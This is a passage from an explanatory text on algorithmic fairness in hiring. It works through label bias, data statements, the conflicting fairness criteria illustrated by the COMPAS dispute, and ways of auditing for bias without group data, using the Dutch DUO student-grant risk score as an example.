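
Ideally, the firm would predict whether an applicant can do the job. Suppose it hired 60 of the 600 men and 20 of the 400 women, and managers rated each hire after a year. The firm would then have four possible prediction targets.

| Candidate label | Who records it, and what may sway them | Files that have it | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked suitable | Recruiters, who read quickly and want to please the manager | 1,000 | 50% | 25% |
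| Hired | Managers, who want someone who fits the team | 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Rated good after a year | The same managers, judging their own choices | 80 | 70% | 80% |
| Judged able by two assessors | Assessors with written criteria and no stake in the vacancy | None yet | Unknown | Unknown |

If managers saw only the applicants whom recruiters had marked suitable, the match between the first two rows doesn't confirm that men are twice as likely to be suitable. In that case, managers hired 60 of the 300 men and 20 of the 100 women they saw, which is 20% of each, so the gap in the hiring figures comes entirely from the recruiters' judgments.

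However, the women who were hired got slightly better yearly ratings than the men, as one would expect if recruiters had held women to a higher standard. This is weak evidence, because two fewer good ratings among the 20 women would remove the difference, and managers' ratings can be biased too. A model trained on these ratings would also learn nothing directly about the 920 applicants whom the firm never hired.

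The remaining option is to use the assessors. Before paying for 200 hours of reading, the firm could have both assessors read a random 50 of the women's files, which would take ten hours. They should find about 12 or 13 suitable women if the recruiters were right, and about 25 if the recruiters turned down half of the suitable women. Chance would typically shift either count by three or four, so the trial would usually distinguish the two cases, provided that the assessors judge well.

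New labels may still be biased even if the assessors don't see applicants' names. An assessor can often guess an applicant's sex from the rest of the CV, and the written criteria can repeat an old bias. If they demand five unbroken years of experience, two impartial assessors will reject the same parents and carers as before. The firm should therefore show the criteria to people who do the job, who can say whether a task needs five years of experience, and to applicants it rejected, who can point out evidence of ability that the form doesn't ask for.

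A firm that can't afford new labels can still choose its features carefully. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues against giving a model every available feature when the label is only a stand-in for the true outcome. A feature does harm if it raises the chance of a favourable label but, among otherwise similar people, goes with a lower chance of the true outcome. Suppose recruiters favour graduates of their own university, who are slightly worse at the job than similar applicants from elsewhere. Including the university would help the model predict the recruiters' marks but make it worse at finding people who are good at the job. To apply this rule, however, the firm needs some evidence of who is good at the job.

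### Data statements

People who later use the firm's files will not know any of this unless someone writes it down. In 2018 Emily Bender, a linguist, and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a short description of a dataset and the people behind it. They designed it for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. A data statement applies VSD's concern with stakeholders to data by identifying who produced the language, who labelled it and who might suffer if a system built on it works badly.

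*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes software that judged the tone of restaurant reviews and gave Mexican restaurants lower scores than others with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" often appears in hostile contexts elsewhere. A developer who knew where the software's language data came from would have had a reason to check for this bias.

According to *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), data statements address all three kinds of bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished. Developers who read a data statement can avoid using the data for a population it doesn't suit, which reduces emergent bias. Writing one helps dataset creators notice preexisting and technical bias in their own material.

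The original version has nine fields. It suits the firm fairly well because CVs are texts. The applicants are the "speakers", and the recruiters, who attach the labels, are the "annotators". A short version for the 1,000 files might look like this, with some details invented.

| Field | What it covers | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Why the dataset contains these texts | Every completed application on file; people who abandoned the form are missing |
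| Language variety | Languages and dialects | English; first language not recorded |
| Speaker demographic | Who wrote the texts | 600 men and 400 women; race and disability not recorded |
| Annotator demographic | Who labelled them, and with what training | Four recruiters, three of them men; no training or written criteria |
| Speech situation | When, where and for whom people wrote | Written to impress an employer, on a form that accepts only unbroken years of employment |
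| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | CVs and short answers about work |
| Recording quality | Faults in capturing the material | Software misread parts of 30 scanned CVs |
| Other | Anything else that matters | Recruiters marked 50% of men and 25% of women suitable; nobody has checked these marks |
| Provenance appendix | Statements for any older datasets included | None |

The annotator field is the most useful one here because it shows that four people produced the "suitable" label without written criteria. Most descriptions of a dataset would give the number of applicants and treat "suitable" as a fact about them.

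Later versions added a summary for readers in a hurry and fields for processing steps, limitations and ethical review. Angelina McMillan-Major and Bender prepared the template for the third version. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), a study of Bavarian dialects, includes a 17-field statement in this format. The maintenance field covers how to report errors and where to find updates. This field would matter to the firm as soon as the assessors' judgements replaced the recruiters' marks.

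Also in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which cover any kind of data. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer several dozen questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. It has more questions about consent and unsuitable uses than the original data statement, and fewer about the background of the people who labeled the data. The firm could use a datasheet and add the annotator field.

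### Whether anyone fills them in, and what they miss

Many dataset creators leave the forms incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Popular datasets may attract better documentation, or good documentation may attract more downloads. The section on considerations for use, where a warning about bias belongs, had the least text.

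In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also received a datasheet consulted it and raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. But the engineers knew someone was observing them, and noticing a problem in a short exercise is easier than delaying a product because of it.

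Even a complete document is limited by what its writers know. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* criticises data statements for not explaining how to find the people a project should involve, so the writers may never hear from those who could correct them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that most formats also rely on description instead of measurement. If a buyer gets no document, Obermeyer and colleagues advise asking the vendor how it defined each group and what share of the training data each group made up.

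Those answers would not have exposed the problem with the hospital's algorithm. Its developers could have truthfully reported how many Black patients the data included, that the label was total medical costs and that the predictions were accurate for both groups. Readers would have spotted the fault only if they already knew that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. Similarly, readers of the firm's statement learn that nobody has checked the recruiters' marks, but someone still has to reread the files to find out whether those marks were right.

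## Choosing a fairness criterion when the criteria conflict

Once the firm knows what its model should predict, it has to decide what fair results for men and women would look like. Researchers have proposed more than twenty tests of this, by a count that Simon and colleagues cite. Some of the most popular are incompatible, so a model that passes one must usually fail another. Somebody therefore has to choose, and the choice affects who suffers from the model's mistakes.

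### The main criteria

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that an applicant is suitable, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model passes the applicant. S is the model's score, from 0 to 1, and A is the applicant's group, m for men or w for women. For example, P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=w) is the share of suitable women whom the model passes.

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model passes the same share of each group | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=w) |
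| Equal opportunity | It passes the same share of each group's suitable members | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A=w) |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and it passes the same share of each group's unsuitable members | The line above, and P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=0, A=w) |
| Predictive parity | Those it passes are equally often suitable | P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=m) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=w) |
| Calibration within groups | Of the people with score s, a share s is suitable in each group | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=m) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=w) = s |

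*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls demographic parity "independence", equalised odds "separation", and the last two "sufficiency".

Demographic parity does not use the labels, which is helpful when nobody trusts them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers. The "80% rule" in American legal writing is a looser version that allows one group's pass rate to be as low as 80% of the other's. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could satisfy demographic parity by choosing men carefully and women at random. They also point out that if the true base rates differ, even a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity. In reading A, where the recruiters' marks are right, such a model passes 50% of the men and 25% of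 the women.

Equal opportunity protects suitable people from rejection. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends it where false negatives matter more than false positives. This is true for the firm, which counts a wrongful rejection as five times as bad as a wasted interview. Equalised odds also protects people who don't have the predicted trait, so it suits decisions in which a false positive hurts someone, as when a court jails a defendant who would not have reoffended.

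Predictive parity matters when people act on the model's predictions. If 80% of the men it passes are suitable but only 57% of the women it passes are, interviewers may start to discount the women. Calibration extends the same idea to scores, and the firm's rule of interviewing anyone with at least a one-sixth chance of being suitable depends on it. But calibration alone guarantees little. In reading A, a model could give every man a score of 0.5 and every woman 0.25 and be perfectly calibrated, yet with a cut-off of 0.3 the firm would interview all the men and none of the women.

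Two other criteria concern individuals. Under individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, similar people must have similar chances of a favourable decision. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to find. Under counterfactual fairness, as *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) describes it, a result is suspect if it would have been different had the person's race been different. It is hard to decide what else about the person would have changed. For example, if a firm compares a woman who took two years off to raise a child with an imaginary man, it is unclear whether he took them off too.

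### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between criteria concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its questionnaire does not ask about race. A positive prediction here means "high risk", so it counts against the defendant, unlike a pass in the hiring example.

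In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as White ones to have been rated low risk. ProPublica called the program biased. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated.

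Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and, at the usual cut-offs, roughly satisfied predictive parity, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off she examined. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the unequal error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

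The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that ProPublica and Northpointe could both appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. ProPublica compared people who had behaved alike, while Northpointe compared people the program had rated alike.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Her argument uses four quantities for each group: the base rate *p*, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity means that the groups have equal PPVs.

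In a group of N people, the number of true positives is N × *p* × (1 − FNR), and the number of false positives is N × (1 − *p*) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Setting the ratio of the first two quantities equal to this and solving for FPR gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate depends only on its base rate, PPV and FNR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives.

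Suppose that in reading A the firm's model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, passed | 240 | 80 |
| Suitable, rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, passed | 60 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 240 | 280 |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1/3 |
| False positive rate | 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% | 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6.7% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails equalised odds, because an unsuitable man is three times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable woman. It also fails demographic parity, because it passes half of the men and a quarter of the women.

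The firm can equalize the false positive rates only by creating another difference between men and women. If it gives women the men's error rates, it passes 80 suitable and 60 unsuitable women, and their PPV drops to 57%. If it instead keeps the PPV at 80% and lowers the men's false positive rate to 6.7%, it can pass only 80 of the 300 suitable men. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data. Giving Black defendants the White false positive rate at an equal PPV would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

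The recorded reoffending rates in those data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If both groups had the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the formula would give a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was larger, mainly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

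### The theorem for scores and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's formula covers yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

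A short calculation shows why. Let suitable people have an average score of *x* in both groups, and unsuitable people an average of *y*. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of suitable people in the group, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. This rearranges to

*y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In reading A, if suitable people average 0.7, unsuitable men must average 0.3 and unsuitable women 0.1. The two values of *y* are equal only if prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0) or *p* is the same in both groups. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human recruiters.

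### How wrong labels create a false conflict

In reading B, where recruiters turned down half of the suitable women, the true base rate is 50% for both sexes, so the criteria need not conflict. A model could pass 160 of the 200 suitable women and 40 of the 200 unsuitable ones, which would give women the same pass rate, error rates and PPV as the men in the table above.

The firm would not see this in its files. If the recruiters had rejected suitable women at random, they would have marked as suitable only 80 of the 160 suitable women whom the model passes.

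| Result for women | Against the truth | Against the recruiters' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable women passed | 80% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Share of unsuitable women passed | 20% | 120 of 300 = 40% |
| Share of passed women who are suitable | 80% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

This even-handed model seems to favour women when judged by the recruiters' marks, because it appears to pass twice as large a share of unsuitable women as of unsuitable men. An auditor who trusted the marks might order a correction that brought back the recruiters' bias. The true positive rate is still accurate, because the women whom the recruiters marked suitable are a random sample of all the suitable women. If the recruiters had mainly marked down women with career gaps, the true positive rate could be misleading too.

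COMPAS may have the same problem. Chouldechova warns that the records show who was caught rather than who reoffended. In 2015 American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% are not equally accurate, and the conflict between the criteria could be smaller or larger than those rates suggest.

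### How much the criteria conflict in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. How restrictive this is depends largely on what counts as "nearly". Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in PPV between groups makes a wide range of error rates possible.

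*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues in which models could approximately satisfy several criteria at once, and models that predicted better did so more easily. Reading A shows this effect. The table sets the same error rates for both sexes and shows how far apart their PPVs must then be.

| Suitable people passed | Unsuitable people passed | PPV, men | PPV, women | Gap |
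|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 57% | 23 points |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 98% | 2% | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

The firm can also spread the difference across the criteria. With a model about as good as the one in the middle row, it might pass 92% of suitable and 12% of unsuitable men, and 87% of suitable and 7% of unsuitable women. The PPVs would be 88% for men and 81% for women, so no gap would exceed eight points.

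Elzayn and Goldin express this pattern as an equation for models whose scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. They take a weighted sum of two kinds of differences between groups: differences in the scores of people with the same outcome, and differences in the outcomes of people with the same score. This sum, a measure of total unfairness, equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the group is spread across the two outcomes. In reading A, women are 25% of the suitable applicants and 50% of the unsuitable ones, a difference of 25 points. In reading B, they are 40% of both, so the sum is zero.

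The equation implies that a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and that one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on standard datasets mostly show such exchanges. However, violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a total of zero does not prove that a model is fair.

Another approach is to apply the criteria at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group, but employers should take legal advice first. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that, under EU law, less favourable treatment on a protected ground is direct discrimination even if unintentional. A higher cut-off for men could be direct discrimination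 in this sense.

### Whether the criteria measure fairness at all

Computer scientists proposed most of these criteria, and some philosophers doubt that they capture what fairness means. Simon and colleagues report Reuben Binns's criticism that most of the criteria lack a developed theory of fairness and apply a fixed list of protected groups regardless of context. A firm can calculate every measure in this section and still be unable to explain why an unequal result would be unfair to anyone.

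In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that, of eleven criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the number on the label is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

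| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The method violates every criterion except calibration because room B has more borderline cases, even though the base rates are equal and nobody has treated either room unfairly. The example also shows that the firm can't assume it will satisfy all the criteria in reading B, since equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it.

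Something similar can happen with applicants. Suppose that in reading A the firm has calibrated scores and uses its one-sixth cut-off for everyone. It gives 400 men and 100 women a score of 0.7, and 200 men and 300 women a score of 0.1. It then passes 280 of the 300 suitable men (93%) but only 70 of the 100 suitable women. To pass 93% of the suitable women too, it would have to interview about 230 of the women who scored 0.1, and only about 23 of them would be suitable. By the firm's own weights, these interviews would prevent 115 units of harm (23 × 5) but add 207. The firm could also equalise the rates by rejecting more suitable men, but that would help nobody.

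Sharad Goel would probably keep the single cut-off. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, he argues that treating people with similar risks alike is often better, and that demanding equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks fairness means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group, which can justify different cut-offs when the same error harms one group more.

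The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports David Grant's reply that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would succeed have trouble showing it. The 30 suitable women with scores of 0.1 may be in that position. If the form has no place for the work they did during a career break, their low scores are correct given the data, but the firm is responsible for collecting so little. Hardt and colleagues make the related point that their criteria give the decision-maker a reason to collect better information. This seems the best argument for equal opportunity in hiring, where the employer designs the form.

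In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that the coin example differs from predictions about people. Each label describes a single coin, which someone could have tossed many times. Nobody can measure one applicant's chance of success that way, so a model infers it from data about other people. They consider this difference morally relevant because a person has some claim to be treated as an individual. Their argument allows that the other criteria may be necessary for predictions about people, but does not by itself show that any of them is.

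Calibration has critics too. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual defence of calibration, that a score should mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 50 women score 0.4 and, as calibration requires, 20 of them are suitable. If 8 of the 10 with foreign degrees are suitable, but only 12 of the other 40, then the same score means an 80% chance of being suitable for women with foreign degrees and a 30% chance for the rest. Only a perfect model is calibrated for every possible group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* adds that people do not normally regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently.

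Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the criteria conflict because people tend to examine each decision in isolation. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. An employer can act on some of these arguments, for instance by changing how it recruits, but it still needs a way to check its model.

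Hedden himself accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and the firm can sensibly use these numbers that way. A gap in true positive rates gives the firm a reason to find out why the model misses women, even though it does not prove that the model wrongs them.

### Starting from the worst error

The choice is easier if the firm starts with the harm the model could cause. It can list the errors the model might make, identify whom each would harm, and give priority to the criterion that addresses the most harmful one.

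| Use of the model | Worst error, and who bears it | Criterion to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | A suitable applicant loses the chance of a job | Equal opportunity |
| Jailing defendants before trial | A defendant who would not reoffend goes to jail | Equal false positive rates |
| Offering patients extra care | A patient who needs help does not get it | Equal opportunity |
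| Giving a judge or doctor a score to interpret | A person is misjudged because equal scores stand for different risks | Calibration within groups |

How courts use COMPAS matters more than the program itself. If they used it to offer defendants helpful services, a false positive would mean unneeded help instead of unneeded jail time, and the inequality that ProPublica found would be much less troubling.

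Next, the firm should ask whether it trusts the labels for every group. If not, it can't rely on the error rates or the PPV. Until it has the assessors' labels, it can compare pass rates and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate.

Once the firm trusts its labels, it can compare the base rates and use Chouldechova's formula to work out the drawbacks of its first choice. If the assessors confirm reading A, satisfying both equal opportunity and predictive parity means that 20% of unsuitable men but only 6.7% of unsuitable women get an interview. The firm can accept this difference because an unsuitable applicant loses little by missing an interview. A lower PPV for women would be worse if it led interviewers to distrust female applicants. In the jail example, the same difference in false positive rates would be hard to defend.

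The firm might therefore require that the true positive rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points and their PPVs by no more than ten, with no limit on the difference in false positive rates. If the true positive rates differ by more than five points, the firm would first look for missing evidence about the women it rejected, and only then consider moving a cut-off. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) that people with different interests should help settle such conflicts, so the firm should include these limits in the material it shows to past applicants.

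The firm should set the limits before it tests the model. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer calculates several measures and reports the one that makes the system look fair. There are so many criteria that almost any model will pass one of them.

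## Obtaining the group information that an audit needs

The firm can check its limits for men and women because its application form asks for the applicant's sex. It can't do the same for ethnicity or disability, which the form never recorded. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that privacy law is one reason for such gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on that list, although discrimination law protects them too.

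Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants belong to ethnic minorities. The model passes 60 of them (30%) and 340 of the other 800 (42.5%), so the true gap is 12.5 percentage points. The firm can measure this gap in several ways, but most of them can produce a wrong figure.

### Asking people, or someone who already knows

The simplest method is to ask applicants, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. For example, the firm might send out a questionnaire after announcing its decisions. If 50 of the 60 successful minority applicants reply but only 50 of the 140 rejected ones do, their pass rate among the replies is 50%, when it was actually 30%. If the other applicants reply equally often whatever their result, their rate stays at 42.5%, and the model appears to favour minorities. The firm can avoid this error by asking on the application form, before anyone knows the result. Some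 applicants will still refuse in case a recruiter sees the answer, so the firm should store the answers where recruiters can't access them.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold the information. The firm would send it the applicants' identities and results, and the office would match them to its records and return only totals for each group, so the firm would never learn any individual's ethnicity. However, recent immigrants may be missing from the records, and small totals can reveal information about individuals. Statistics Netherlands therefore rounds groups to the nearest ten and withholds results for groups of fewer than ten people. This protects privacy but distorts the results for small groups. If 16 of 24 applicants passed, the rounded figures would be 20 of 20.

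Published statistics are easier to get but are much weaker evidence. Suppose applicants from a district where 40% of residents belong to minorities pass less often than applicants from a district where 10% do. The model might be rejecting minority applicants more often, or it might be rejecting everyone from the first district more often, whatever their group, and the district totals would look the same in both cases.

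### Guessing from names and addresses

An auditor can also estimate each person's group. In the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, auditors often use a method that Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group, then adjusts this for where the person lives:

odds of belonging to the group = odds from the surname × (share of the group living in the area ÷ share of everyone else living there)

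If 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority, the odds that she does too are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose one in 4,000 members of the minority lives in her neighbourhood, compared with one in 1,000 other people. The odds then fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the firm's method correctly identifies 150 of the 200 minority applicants and wrongly adds 50 others, and the mistakes are unrelated to who passed, the measured gap is 8.6 points instead of the true 12.5. But the mistakes may be related to who passed. If recruiters marked people down for foreign-sounding names, the method will find the worst-treated minority applicants and miss those with common local names. If the 50 it misses passed at a rate of 50% and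 the 150 it finds at 23%, the measured gap is about 15 points, which is larger than the true gap.

Guessing people's groups doesn't avoid privacy law either. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as a special category of personal data, and a guessed ethnicity probably does too.

### The Dutch student grants

Another approach needs no group data. An auditor uses a program to sort people into clusters by their recorded characteristics, looks for clusters that the model treats badly, and then examines who is in them. Holstege and colleagues tried this on a system that had already caused a scandal.

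The Dutch education agency, DUO, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students falsely claimed that they did. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. More than 350,000 students received one. No machine learning was involved, only a fixed formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses, 1.1 for higher vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 120, for a student under 19 with the same postcode as their parents, to 5, for a student aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on the ages in official records and how long the student had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

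Two 19-year-olds who each live seven kilometres from their parents would both get 65 points for this. With no adjustment, the one on the lowest vocational course would score 78 and be high risk, while the one at university would score 52 and not be. The formula doesn't include origin, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against them and announced €61 million in compensation.

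Holstege and colleagues analysed the students of 2014 and 2019 separately. For 2014 they left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, often because DUO didn't know the distance to their parents. That left 214,599. For each student they had the type of education, the age band, the distance band and whether the formula said "high risk". The method, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 and Holstege and colleagues extended, works like this:

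1. Set aside 20% of the students for a final test, and put the rest in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster whose members' results vary most. For a yes-or-no result, this is the one closest to half "high risk" and half not.
3. Split it in two. Each new cluster has a centre, made up of the most common education, age and distance among its members, and each student joins the centre that matches on more characteristics. Update the centres and repeat until students stop moving.
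4. Keep the split if both clusters are above a minimum size. Otherwise, undo it and try another cluster.
5. When no more splits are possible, assign the students from the final test to their nearest centres. Compare the high-risk rate in each cluster with the rate among everyone outside it.

The researchers tried minimum sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and used the one that separated the clusters best. The last step guards against false alarms. A program that searches for differences will find some by chance, and these tend to disappear in new data. In the researchers' simulations, clusters differed in the data used to form them even when there was no bias, but not in the data set aside. Testing many clusters also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%, so the researchers required stronger evidence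 from each test.

The procedure found three clusters for 2014.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
| High risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

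Among the students set aside for testing, 49% of those in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14% of the rest. The 2019 data cover fewer students because new university and higher professional students no longer qualified for the grant. The data formed two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

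### How the researchers checked the clusters

The clustering didn't use the table's last row. The researchers didn't receive any individual's origin, but Statistics Netherlands had supplied totals for students who were born outside Europe or had at least one parent who was. The formula's four types of education, five age bands and eight known distance bands make 160 combinations, and every student with the same combination is in the same cluster. To estimate the share of students with a non-European background in a cluster, the researchers averaged the shares for its combinations, weighted by the number of students in each. If 600 members of a cluster had a combination with a 50% share and 400 had one with a 25% share, the estimate would be 40%.

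The match is good but imperfect. The table's figures imply that about 41,000 of the students had a non-European background, and only about 14,000 of them were in cluster 3. Most members of cluster 3 had a Dutch or other European background. If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be high risk within each cluster, about 28% of those with a non-European background would have been high risk, compared with 18% of the others. An auditor who looked only at cluster 3's 50% high-risk rate would overestimate the gap between the two groups.

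This was also a fairly easy test. The researchers clustered students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, so anyone who read the formula could have predicted much of the result. An earlier audit by the organisation Algorithm Audit, in 2023, had already used the migration totals to show which group to look at. In a new case, someone would have to know enough about vocational students to suspect a link with migration. The check would also be harder with hundreds of features taken from CVs, because almost every combination would belong to a single applicant, and a statistics office would not release figures for it.

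### What clustering can miss

Clustering cannot reveal bias when the people a model treats badly are spread evenly across the recorded characteristics. Suppose the firm's model marks down applicants with foreign surnames, and the auditor clusters applicants by degree and experience. If those with foreign surnames have the same degrees and experience as everyone else, every cluster will have about the same pass rate and the audit will miss the bias.

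Clustering can also miss small groups. With a minimum cluster size of 5,000, a badly treated group of 500 students could never form its own cluster. The firm could set a much lower minimum, but its final test would have only 200 files. A cluster with a tenth of the applicants would have about 20 of those files, so a pass rate of 40% instead of 20% would mean eight people passing instead of four.

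The Dutch audit also examined only the risk scores. DUO's staff used these scores to choose whom to investigate, and any bias in what staff did next would not appear in the clusters. The researchers could not properly compare error rates either, because DUO had manually checked only 3,179 students. They therefore tested for demographic parity by comparing how often the formula classified students in different groups as high risk.

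A difference of this kind isn't always unlawful. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, the Court of Justice found that a pension rule treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination, because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool can't make this judgement and present it as a starting point for human experts. That seems the right use for it, because the firm can use a bad cluster to decide where to look, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is fair.

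### What EU law allows

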